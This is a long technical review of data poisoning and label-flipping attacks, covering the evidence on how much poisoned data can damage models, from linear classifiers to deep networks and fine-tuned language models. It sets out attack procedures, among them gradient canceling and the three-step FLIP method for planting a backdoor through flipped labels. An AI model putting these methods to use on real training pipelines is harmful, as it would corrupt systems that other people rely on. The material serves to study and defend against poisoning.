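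The errors seem to grow with the size of the network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), the estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They were highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large image collection. Weight decay, network width and the choice of test example also affected their accuracy.

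Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small GPT-2-type language models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed all sentences containing a certain grammatical construction or fact, trained a second model without them, and kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right. They checked whether three approximations of the influence formula ranked the removed sentences highly. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. If the same holds for poisoned text, an investigator using influence scores could find related material without identifying the poison.

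### How the clean loss grows with the amount of poison

The same expansion predicts how much damage a small amount of poison does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replace a share ε of the clean data with poison. To first order, the parameters move by −εH⁻¹g, where g is the average gradient of the poison at the clean optimum. The loss on clean data is at its minimum there, so a small move raises it in proportion to ε². Doubling a small amount of poison should therefore roughly quadruple the damage. In the ten-example model, going from one flip to two multiplies the added loss by 3.2 rather than four, because a tenth of the training set is no longer a small amount.

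Halder and colleagues developed their theory to explain their own training runs, which depart from this quadratic law. They had trained language models in the style of OLMo, an open model family, on text with a controlled fraction corrupted, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The rise approximately followed a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They proved that no such exponent can arise under the standard assumptions that the loss is smooth and its minimum curves upwards in every direction, so at least one of those assumptions must fail in real pre-training.

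They suspect that flat directions of the loss are the cause. A small amount of poison can move the parameters very far in these directions, and longer training lets them move further. They found numerical evidence that a model with 168 million parameters has enough nearly flat directions for this explanation to work. They acknowledge that the link to language models rests on modelling hypotheses they have not established. If the exponent is below 2, low poisoning rates do more harm than a quadratic law fitted to experiments at high rates would predict.

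### Parameter corruption

An attacker who can write to a trained model can change its parameters directly, without working through gradients and curvature. Gradient-based parameter corruption moves them in a direction that raises the loss, up to a fixed relative distance (the size of the change divided by the size of the original parameters). Lu and colleagues compared it with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), an attack they had published in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. TGDA looks for added training examples that maximise the loss on separate validation data after the model has trained on clean and poisoned data together. These are the results on MNIST, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

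| Model | Change from poisoning | Accuracy lost (points) | Change from corruption | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.45 | 2.79 | 1.0 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 0.55 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.5 | 24.78 |

Poisoning moved the logistic regression more than twice as far as corruption did but caused about a twenty-fifth of the damage. Even random changes did more damage than poisoning. The same model lost 11.11 points after a random change of relative size 0.1. This is probably because a poisoned model still trains on all the clean data, so it moves mostly in directions that do little harm on those data, while a random change can go in any direction.

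The corruption figures are not the maximum possible damage at a given distance. At a relative distance of 0.1, random changes did more damage than gradient-based ones in all three models. In the convolutional network, random changes did 27.13 points of damage and gradient-based ones did 0.44.

### Which parameters poisoned data can reach

The gap raises the question of whether poisoned data could ever produce the corrupted parameters. Lu and colleagues answer it with a balance of gradients. Let g_clean(w) be the average gradient of the clean data at the target parameters w, let g_poison(w) be the average gradient of the poisoned data there, and let ε be the ratio of added poison to clean data. Training can settle at w only if

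g_clean(w) + ε g_poison(w) = 0.

The target parameters are reachable if some set of poisoned data satisfies this equation. The less poisoned data there is, the larger its average gradient must be. At a 3% ratio of poisoned to clean data, the average poisoned gradient must be 33 times as large as the average clean gradient and point in the opposite direction.

In linear regression with squared error, an attacker who can freely choose inputs and outputs can create a single example with an arbitrarily large gradient in any direction. Any positive amount of poisoned data is then enough to reach any target parameters.

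Logistic regression limits how strongly each poisoned example can push in one direction along w. Taking the dot product of the balance equation with w leaves one number for the clean data and one for the poison. Each poisoned example contributes −t/(1 + e^t), where t = y w·x is positive if the target model agrees with the example's label. The attacker can make this contribution as large as they like, but can't push it below about −0.28, its value at t ≈ 1.28. When t is close to zero, the example has little effect along w, and when t is large, the target model already fits the example, so its gradient is close to zero.

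If w·g_clean(w) is positive, the clean data pull the weights back towards zero, and the poison has to push them outwards with its limited force. The ratio of poison must then be at least

τ = w·g_clean(w) / 0.28.

If w·g_clean(w) is negative, the threshold is zero. For two-class logistic regression, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary if the attacker may use any inputs.

In the ten-example model, suppose the attacker wants the weight that five flips produce, −0.405. The average clean gradient at that weight is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, its product with the weight is 0.203, and the threshold is 0.73. An attacker who only adds examples therefore needs at least eight, even if they can choose any inputs. If the added examples must also have x = 1, reaching that exact weight takes the equivalent of 12.5 negative examples. Five flips are enough because each one removes a positive example and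 adds a negative one.

Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on a simple two-dimensional dataset, where their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the amount of poison reached the threshold. On another small problem, the threshold was 0.67, and the attack failed with a poisoning ratio of 0.52 at every learning rate they tried. After they divided the target weights by 1.1, the threshold fell to about 0.51 and the attack succeeded with the same ratio.

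Dividing the weights of a linear classifier by a positive number changes its confidence but none of its predictions. The attacker can therefore choose among many parameter settings with identical behaviour, and the less confident ones are easier to reach. For logistic regression on MNIST, halving the target weights lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the damage at a 3% ratio from 22.97 to 44.11 points. The threshold for one set of parameters may therefore not apply to another set that produces the same behaviour.

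### Why the threshold guarantees less for neural networks

For a neural network, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. Lu and colleagues derive it only from a single sum over the final layer's gradients. The same poisoned examples must also balance the gradients of every earlier layer at the same time. The final layer receives only features that the earlier layers can compute from some input, which further limits the gradients that poisoned examples can produce.

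Even with a perfect balance, training may not end at the target. The loss of a deep network has many points where the gradient is zero, and a network that starts from random parameters may end at a different one. Training therefore isn't guaranteed to reach the exact target when the ratio is above the threshold, although it cannot do so when the ratio is below it.

The threshold also depends on the number of classes. The constant of 0.28 is for two classes. The proven version for c classes uses a larger constant, about 1.10 for ten classes, which makes the threshold about four times lower. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class figure in their ten-class experiments because it matched the results better.

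The threshold should be read as a rule of thumb there. One of the paper's tests used logistic-regression weights that TGDA had produced on MNIST with a ratio of 1. The reported threshold for those weights is 2.33. If that were a strict minimum, training that had converged could not have produced them at a ratio of 1. The ten-class version of the threshold is about 0.59, which is consistent with the result.

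### Gradient canceling

Lu and colleagues turn the balance equation into an attack called gradient canceling. It starts from target parameters that already make the model behave badly, usually ones produced by parameter corruption. The attack computes the average gradient of the clean data at these parameters, then holds both the parameters and the gradient fixed.

The attack starts with a random sample of clean training examples as the poison. It calculates the sample's average gradient at the target parameters, multiplies it by ε and adds the clean gradient. The squared length of the sum measures how far the two gradients are from cancelling. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers in each poisoned input to reduce that length, and the process repeats. An optional step returns the inputs to an allowed range, such as valid pixel values.

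Lu and colleagues tested the result by training a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The gradient canceling attack itself needs no retraining. Its target parameters are chosen in advance, so unlike TGDA, it doesn't have to estimate how the trained parameters respond to each change in the poison.

The largest test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Its clean accuracy was 94.95%. Direct parameter corruption lowered this by 21.69 percentage points, and the poisoning attacks lowered it by the following amounts.

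| Poison relative to clean data | Gradient canceling | TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.73 | 5.54 |
| 10% | 16.40 | 6.28 |
| 100% | 18.33 | 17.21 |
| 129% (the reported threshold) | 19.98 | not reported |

At a ratio of 3%, gradient canceling did about two and a half times as much damage as TGDA, so much of the earlier gap between poisoning and corruption was due to weak attacks. Some of the gap remained, since even at the reported threshold the poisoned network lost slightly less accuracy than the corrupted one. The results were similar for ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. That network lost 24.77 points of accuracy from corruption and 13.22 from gradient canceling at a ratio of 3%.

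Gradient canceling did 63% of the full damage to ResNet-18 at a ratio far below both versions of the threshold, which are about 0.33 for ten classes and 1.29 for two. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns only the exact target parameters. The poisoned network presumably reached different parameters that also performed badly. A high threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is safe from poisoning.

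Some of the damage may depend on unrealistic inputs. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues also limited the poisoned images to the range of the clean data. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, this reduced the damage by 39% to 51%, depending on the model, but the attack still did much more damage than TGDA. They do not report this comparison for ResNet-18.

The large gradients can also make the poison easier to detect. Sever, a defence that removes training examples with outlying gradients, reduced the accuracy loss in logistic regression from 22.79 to 12.81 points. It was much less effective against the range-limited images, reducing the accuracy loss only from 11.28 to 9.66 points.

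### Testing the threshold on single targets

Xu and colleagues use the threshold to predict, without running an attack, which test images are hard to poison. They start from a clean model and take one gradient step towards the wrong class, just large enough to change the prediction for the target image. The length of this step is their poisoning distance. They then calculate the reachability threshold for the resulting parameters.

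They compared both measures with actual attacks on ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 1%. For each of the ten true classes, they identified the easiest and hardest wrong classes to induce. The average threshold was higher for the harder class for every true class except dogs and horses. The poisoning distance also ranked the pair correctly for every true class except cats and horses. The threshold varied so much between images that its standard deviation was usually larger than its average.

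All twenty average thresholds were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% of poison that Xu and colleagues used. The corresponding attack success rates ranged from 57% to 99%, so meeting the necessary condition by a wide margin did not guarantee success.

This work applies the threshold to a new problem but does not tighten it. Nobody appears to have published a tighter version for deep networks, or a test on networks much larger than ResNet-34. Lu and colleagues suggest one way to tighten it. Their necessary condition uses one weighted sum of the final layer's gradients. Other weightings would give other necessary conditions, and the strictest of these would give the tightest threshold.

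### What flipped labels can reach

The gradient-canceling experiments altered the inputs of the poisoned examples and kept their labels, so they do not measure what flipped labels can do. In principle, unlimited changes to inputs can produce any mislabelled example. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog while keeping the label "cat" gives the same training example as relabelling a picture of a dog as "cat". But an attacker who can only flip labels has to use the inputs already in the training set.

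For logistic regression, the flip identity makes this restriction exact. Whatever the target weights, flipping an example's label adds that example's yx to the total gradient. The attacker can reach the target only if some set of these vectors sums to the negative of the total clean gradient there. Ten examples can be labeled in 1,024 ways, but if their inputs are identical, only the number of positive labels matters, and the weight can take just nine finite values.

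In a deep network, the vector for each flip is y times the gradient of the score at the target parameters. An attacker who only flips labels can choose which of these vectors to use but cannot change their length or direction, whereas gradient canceling can do so by changing the inputs. If the unflipped examples count as the clean data, meeting the reachability threshold is still necessary, because limiting the attacker's choice of poison cannot make a target easier to reach.

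Flipping a label also removes a correct example, which helps the attacker. When Lu and colleagues replaced random clean examples with gradient-canceling poisons instead of adding the poisons to the clean data, the damage to logistic regression rose only from 22.97 to 23.10 points. An attacker who chooses which correct labels to remove could gain more, as happened with the five flips in the ten-example model.

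## How deep networks respond to flipped labels

A deep network can learn labels that bear no relation to its inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. On ImageNet, a larger version learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

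A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correctly labelled MNIST image and added 100 randomly labelled copies of each. A convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every clean one, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy.

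Part of the explanation is that Rolnick and colleagues' labels still carried information about the correct class. Each MNIST image kept its correct label and gained 100 random ones, a tenth of which were right on average. The correct label therefore appeared about 11 times and each wrong label about 10 times. In Zhang and colleagues' fully random labels, the correct class was no more likely than any other.

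That doesn't explain everything, because Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with only some of the labels randomised. Those networks fitted every wrong label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The MNIST network could not have done the same, since no network can fit 101 conflicting labels for one image. But when Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on different images instead of copies, the results were almost identical. Something in training must favour the correct labels even when the network could learn the wrong ones.

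### Shared patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks learned patterns common to many images before they memorised individual wrong labels.

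The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to the gradients. Gradients from wrongly labelled examples point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel, while those from correctly labelled examples of a class reinforce each other. Suppose a ten-class dataset contains 100 photographs of cats, 80 labelled "cat" and 20 with various wrong labels. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for "cat" is the predicted probability of "cat", minus 1 if the label is "cat". The correct labels contribute 80 × (0.1 − 1) = −72 and the wrong ones 20 × 0.1 = 2, for a total of −70. Training therefore raises the score for "cat" through whatever features the photographs share.

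This stops once the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. The correct labels then contribute −16 and the wrong ones +16, so the shared features can't reduce the loss any further. A network stopped at this point classifies all 100 photographs as cats, as the plurality calculation predicts. Its loss is still far from zero, because each wrong label adds about 3.8 and each correct one 0.22. The network can reduce the loss further only by using details that distinguish one photograph from another, and it then gives the wrong label to test photographs with similar details.

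Early stopping, which ends training when validation accuracy peaks, therefore works as a defence against random flips. It also limits how far the flips move the parameters. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that networks with very many parameters must move far from their random starting weights to fit wrong labels. But a developer needs reliable validation labels to know when to stop, and an attacker may have flipped those too.

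Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also slows memorisation. Arpit and colleagues found it the most effective of several methods at doing so without harming accuracy on real data. According to *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on random labels with data augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops) memorise the labels mainly in the last layers. The earlier layers still compute useful features, so a network can lose its accuracy but keep most of what it has learned about images.

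### Long training on pre-trained networks

Most developers now start from a pre-trained network and fine-tune it on their own data. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 40 epochs, or passes through the training data, well past the peak in test accuracy. The second and third columns of the table show how many training labels differed from the model's prediction.

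| Wrong labels in training | Labels not fitted after 2 epochs | Labels not fitted after 40 epochs | Test accuracy after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| 20% random | 22.0% | 0.2% | 90.6% |
| 40% human errors | 39.5% | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| 60% random | 61.0% | 1.9% | 48.1% |

After two epochs, the model's predictions differed from about as many labels as were wrong, as expected if it predicted the true class for almost every image. After 40 epochs, it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, so pre-training did not prevent memorisation here. With 60% of the labels wrong at random, accuracy fell to 48.1%, even though the plurality limit for ten classes is 90%.

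Li and colleagues also tested whether accuracy was low because the model had too few correct labels. They removed the examples that their detection method flagged, 56% of the training set in the last row of the table, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%. Removing the same number of examples at random gave only 49.9%, so the wrong labels caused the low accuracy.

Memorisation also makes flipped labels harder to find. A common method treats examples with high loss as suspicious. Li and colleagues scored detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. On the human errors, the AUC of the loss fell from 0.98 after two epochs of training to 0.76 after 40.

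Li and colleagues' own method uses gradients and still had an AUC of 0.97 at the end of training. An example's gradient is the product of a direction and 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. As the model fits a wrong label, 1 − p approaches zero, but the gradient keeps a pattern across the parameters that often resembles the true class once the auditor relabels the example. The method rescales every gradient to the same total size and compares these patterns. It did much worse on text, with an average AUC of 0.72. On news articles with 37% wrong labels, it flagged no more than 1% of the examples used to train one language model, RoBERTa. Li and colleagues tested human, web and random errors, but no flips chosen by an attacker.

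### Pre-training, network size and the amount of data

Pre-training does help when fine-tuning is short. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 labels for ten epochs from three starting points: random weights, ImageNet weights, and weights from self-supervised learning on the CIFAR-10 images. The self-supervised method teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of an image as the same, without using labels. These are the test accuracies.

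| Random flips | Random start | ImageNet weights | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Flipped labels cannot corrupt features that a network learned without labels, at least until fine-tuning changes them. At a flip rate of 80%, self-supervised pre-training raised accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. The advantage shrinks as training continues. In a run of 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the pre-trained network also overfitted the wrong labels, but more slowly than the randomly initialized one.

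Freezing the pre-trained features limits the damage further. Szczecina and colleagues tried this with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, on satellite images. At a flip rate of 40%, full fine-tuning lost 3.8 points of accuracy, while training only a linear classifier on the frozen features lost 1.9. However, the frozen version started with lower accuracy, and the two ended within half a point of each other.

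The evidence on network size is mixed. In the MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per clean one, a single-layer perceptron reached about 40% accuracy, less than half that of the convolutional network. Arpit and colleagues saw no relationship between a network's capacity and its accuracy when they randomised CIFAR-10 labels. In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) found that larger standard vision transformers outperformed smaller ones even under moderate to high label noise. Swin transformers, which have a different design, were less robust at every noise level. A larger network can memorise more, but it may also learn the shared patterns faster and better.

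More data helps more reliably. With ten random labels for each clean one, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean MNIST labels to reach 90% accuracy. They needed about 10,000 when the ratio rose to 50, so the total training set grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000. They also chose the best of four learning rates at each noise level, which a developer unaware of the noise would not know to do. The theorem in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* applies to certain deep networks up to the plurality limit, but only as the amount of data grows without bound.

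### Fine-tuned language models

Khan and Misri (2026) directly compared a deep model with a linear one in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a text transformer with 395 million parameters, to choose between named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. They also trained logistic regression on word and character counts, using the same 2,818 examples and the same wrong labels.

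| Wrong labels in training | ModernBERT accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20% to an easily confused option | 79.4% | 75.8% |

The transformer lost less accuracy in every row, and at 40% it lost less than half as much. Only the transformer was pre-trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Each of the transformer's noisy results also comes from a single run. When trained on half the data, it lost 5.6 points with 20% random flips, instead of 3.4.

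The transformer's confidence is consistent with the shared-patterns explanation. When 40% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned only the share of each label should give the correct answer a probability of at most about 60%. At that rate, ModernBERT's average confidence was 54%, well below its accuracy, after only four epochs of training. However, Khan and Misri point out that the low confidence could also come from their training program, which adjusts the model's confidence using held-back data with the same proportion of wrong labels.

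Sending every flip to one easily confused option did more than twice as much harm as spreading the flips at random. The targeted flips were both more concentrated and more plausible, and Khan and Misri did not separate the two effects. The older MNIST experiments suggest that concentration matters more. In those experiments, plausible wrong labels did slightly less harm than arbitrary ones, and accuracy fell sharply only when one wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

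Results can vary greatly between runs when correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only a small margin. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports on three language models trained to label 10,000 reviews as positive or negative. With 40% of the labels flipped, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was 95.7%, 83.5% or 27.2%, depending on the random seed, compared with about 94% without flips. A single run at this flip rate is therefore weak evidence of which model is more robust. The smaller GPT-2 scored 75.5% in the main results, where an influence score selected the labels to flip, and 82.3% when the same share of labels was flipped at random.

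Wrong reference answers play a similar role to flipped labels in reinforcement learning that rewards a model when its final answer matches the reference. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models trained with up to 30% wrong references mostly performed about as well as models trained with clean ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports performance losses of up to 11.4%, which grew with the share of wrong answers. The findings are compatible if most of the loss occurs when more than 30% of the answers are wrong. Memorisation also matters, because a Llama model fitted wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as correct ones and was less robust than models that learned more slowly.

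### Ten models on malware

Bhargava and Stamp compared ten models on 8,054 malware samples from seven families. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels at random within each family. Nine of the models can be compared by their input, which was based on opcodes, the basic instructions in a program. Some received opcode frequencies, weighted to emphasise distinctive opcodes, and others received the first 4,096 opcodes as a 64 × 64 image. The tenth model, Gaussian naive Bayes, performed badly even on clean data.

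| Model | Input | Clean accuracy | Response to flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Frequencies | About 98% | Most robust |
| Support vector machine | Frequencies | About 96% | Almost unchanged up to 60% |
| Gradient boosting machine | Frequencies | About 98% | Close to the perceptron |
| XGBoost, LightGBM | Frequencies | About 98% | Slightly better than random forest |
| Random forest | Frequencies | About 98% | Steady, almost linear decline |
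| MobileNet | Image | About 96% | Slightly better than the convolutional network |
| Convolutional network | Image | About 96% | Similar to random forest |
| DenseNet | Image | Poor | Erratic |

Depth alone cannot explain this ranking, because the multilayer perceptron is a neural network too. It was trained on frequencies and the other three networks on images, so the comparison does not show that convolutional networks are fragile. The images may have been harder to learn from. They include only the first 4,096 opcodes, and each opcode is assigned an arbitrary brightness, so similar shades need not represent similar instructions. When the shared patterns are weak, the network has less to learn before it starts memorising. Training the perceptron on the images, or a convolutional network on the frequencies, would help to separate the effect of the model from that of its input.

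DenseNet's results are even weaker evidence about robustness, because Bhargava and Stamp found it hard to train and suspected that they had too little data for it. They report no repeat runs for any model, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

The families are also unequal in size. Winwebsec makes up 54% of the data, and the three largest families make up 96.9%. A model that recognised none of the other four families could therefore score 96.9%, which is more than the support vector machine and two of the image models achieved with no labels flipped. The support vector machine may be making serious errors on the small families even though its accuracy curve is flat.

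Flipping the same proportion of labels in every family harms small families more. Harebot has only 53 samples. If the flipped labels are spread evenly over the wrong families, a 20% flip rate leaves about 42 Harebot samples correctly labelled and mislabels about 267 samples from other families as Harebot. About 86% of the samples labelled "Harebot" then belong to other families. A model can still classify Harebot correctly if it can distinguish Harebot samples from the rest, but it has very few correctly labelled examples to learn from.

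### Why the random forest did badly here

The random forest was the least robust of these models in the malware study but the most stable in Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST experiment. The malware study's higher flip rates explain only part of this difference, because the forest's accuracy there fell steadily from the start as the flip rate rose.

A weaker training signal doesn't explain it either. With c classes and evenly spread flips at rate p, the reduction in Gini impurity from any split is multiplied by (1 − pc/(c − 1))², which extends the two-class result of Ghosh and colleagues. At a flip rate of 20%, this factor is 0.60 for MNIST's ten classes and 0.59 for the seven malware families, so good splits should have been about equally hard to find in both datasets.

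How the trees combine may matter more. If a tree grows until each leaf holds a single training example, it predicts that example's label, whether right or wrong, and its accuracy falls roughly linearly as the flip rate rises. A forest avoids this if its trees match a test input to different training examples, since the errors then tend to cancel in the vote. Trees can differ a lot when they choose among 784 pixels, but if a few opcodes are enough to separate the malware families, the trees may resemble one another and repeat the same mistakes. The almost linear decline fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it. Requiring more training examples in each leaf would be a simple test, because each leaf would then predict the majority label among its examples.

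### A rare class and 48 flipped labels

Random flips affect every class, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small convolutional network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen truck recordings, about 0.5% of the total, as cars. The network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, on average over three runs. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

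The figure of 0.5% makes the attack look smaller than it was. Dahme flipped the labels of 26% of the trucks in the training set, which contained about 182. He also divided the number of flips by the size of the full dataset, including recordings used for testing. The training portion was probably about 70% of the data, which would make the poisoning rate 0.7%.

Dahme uses a simple bound to explain why overall accuracy can hide such an attack. Let b be the class's share of the test data, a the model's accuracy on that class and r its accuracy on everything else. Overall accuracy is then

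ba + (1 − b)r.

If an attack lowers a to a′ and leaves r unchanged, overall accuracy falls by b(a − a′). Since a − a′ can't exceed 1, the drop is at most b. Even misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points. This bound holds for any model, as long as the attack doesn't affect the other classes.

A small drop in accuracy may be noticeable, although Dahme suggests otherwise. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set containing 39 trucks, which would be 15% of all the trucks. If the test set also contains 15% of each other class, it has about 1,440 recordings, and the standard error of its overall accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points. A drop of 2.6 points would be almost three times that. Comparing the clean and poisoned models on the same recordings would make the drop even easier to notice.

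The reported results are also difficult to reconcile. Dahme reports that the clean network mistook about 0% of trucks for cars. If the clean network classified nearly all the trucks correctly, overall accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 points when the poisoned network misclassified 37 of the 39, but it did not change. Either the poisoned network improved on other classes by the same amount, or the clean network was already getting most of the trucks wrong. The second seems more likely, because the clean network's accuracy of 87.6% is only 3.2 points higher than it would be if the network labelled everything a car.

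The size of the attack raises the same doubt. After the flips, 74% of the training trucks still had the correct label. Suppose trucks make up a share s of the recordings with a particular sound, and the rest are cars. Relabelling 26% of the trucks reduces their share to 0.74s, so the most common label changes only if s was between 50% and about 68%. For this to cause 96% of trucks to be classified as cars, nearly all trucks would need to have sounds in that ambiguous range. A network could do worse than this calculation predicts, particularly with so few examples, but the clean error rate of about 0% makes such ambiguity unlikely.

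Increasing the number of flips made almost no difference. Dahme reports a success rate of 94.9% with 96 flips and 95.7% with 192. The figure of 192 is a problem because the training set contains fewer trucks than that. Adding a visible trigger to the recordings' spectrograms (images of their frequencies over time) also changed nothing, and the network misclassified 94.87% of trucks as cars with and without it. Dahme concludes that flipping labels in a rare class makes the trigger redundant, but a network trained on correct labels would produce the same pattern if it already failed on trucks. The experiment therefore illustrates how overall accuracy can hide a failure on trucks, but it is weak evidence that 48 flips caused that failure.

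### Measuring each class

The bound is a good reason to report accuracy for each class. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. With six classes, a complete failure on trucks can lower balanced accuracy by up to 16.7 points, compared with 2.7 for overall accuracy. For Harebot the corresponding figures are 14.3 and 0.7. A confusion matrix would also show how often the model mistakes each class for each other one. The flip rate should be reported for each class too, since 0.5% of a dataset can be a quarter of one class.

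Rare classes are harder to measure precisely. With 37 of 39 trucks misclassified, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 83% to 99%. A sample of 39 is enough to detect a near-total failure, but a ten-point change would be only four trucks. Retraining the network with new seeds does not add trucks to the test set. If Bhargava and Stamp had held out a fifth of their data, they would have had about 11 Harebot samples, and each mistake would have moved that family's accuracy by nine points. Testing for attacks on such classes requires collecting more examples of them.

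The malware study does not show whether the support vector machine still recognised all seven families at a flip rate of 60% or only the three large ones. Per-class accuracy on ordinary inputs would show this, though it would not reveal a backdoor.

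## Stronger attacks on deep networks

Random flips usually leave the correct label in the majority, and a deep network learns the majority label first. An attacker who knows more about the data or the model can get around this protection. Published attacks on deep networks differ mainly in what the attacker can change. Some change only labels, one adds mislabelled copies of an example, and others alter images slightly and keep the labels.

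### Planting a backdoor through labels alone

The square backdoor in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment worked because the square appeared in the training images. An attacker who supplies only labels can't add it to the images. FLIP, the attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, instead searches for label flips that affect training in the same way as a conventional backdoor.

The attacker's ideal labels would maximise the attack success rate plus a multiple of clean accuracy after training. Finding these labels is an intractable two-level problem, which FLIP replaces with an easier one in three steps.

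1. The attacker trains "expert" networks on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and saves their parameters along the way.
2. From saved parameters θₖ, one training step on a batch with triggered images leads to θₖ₊₁. A step from the same point on the clean versions of those images, with adjustable labels, leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².
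3. The adjusted labels are mixtures of classes, so the attacker converts them into ordinary flips. The images whose strongest wrong class most exceeds the correct one get that wrong label.

If the ratio in step 2 were zero throughout training, training on clean images with the adjusted labels would reproduce the expert exactly. The attacker looks for label flips that together produce a gradient close to that of triggered images. In one test, the gradient from the relabelled images first pointed the same way as the clean gradient, then turned towards the expert's after about 200 batches.

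The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network. The trigger was a faint wave pattern meant to make the network classify trucks as deer. For comparison, Jha, Hayase and Oh also relabelled randomly chosen trucks as deer. With no labels flipped, clean accuracy was 92.38%.

| Flipped labels | FLIP: attack success | FLIP: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy |
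|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.2% | 91.73% | 7.7% | 91.71% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 90.68% | 16.2% | 90.95% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 89.87% | 23.0% | 90.04% |
| 5,000 | not reported | not reported | 94.9% | 82.97% |

The random flips probably planted no backdoor. Trucks make up a tenth of the test images, so if all the lost accuracy was on trucks, 1,000 random flips made the network misclassify an additional 14% or so of ordinary trucks. That is close to the 16.2% success rate on trucks with the trigger. The same calculation gives 23% for 1,500 flips and 94% for 5,000, which relabel every truck in the training set. These networks seem to confuse trucks with deer whether or not the trigger is present. FLIP is different, because the accuracy it lost with 1,000 flips would account for misclassifying only about 17% of ordinary trucks.

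FLIP's success depends heavily on the trigger and the victim's network. With 1,000 flipped labels, it succeeded on 81.2% of truck images containing the trigger in ResNet-18 and 48.0% in VGG-19, an older convolutional design. With a trigger of three altered pixels, it succeeded on only 21.2% in ResNet-32.

FLIP was more sensitive to how much of the training data the attacker knew than to whether the attacker knew the victim's architecture. With 1,500 flips, labels designed on ResNet-32 succeeded 98.0% of the time against ResNet-18, while labels designed on ResNet-18 itself succeeded 82.4% of the time, so a white-box result is not always the worst case. In a more extreme mismatch, where the victim trained only the last layer of a large pre-trained vision transformer, 1,500 flips succeeded 40% of the time.

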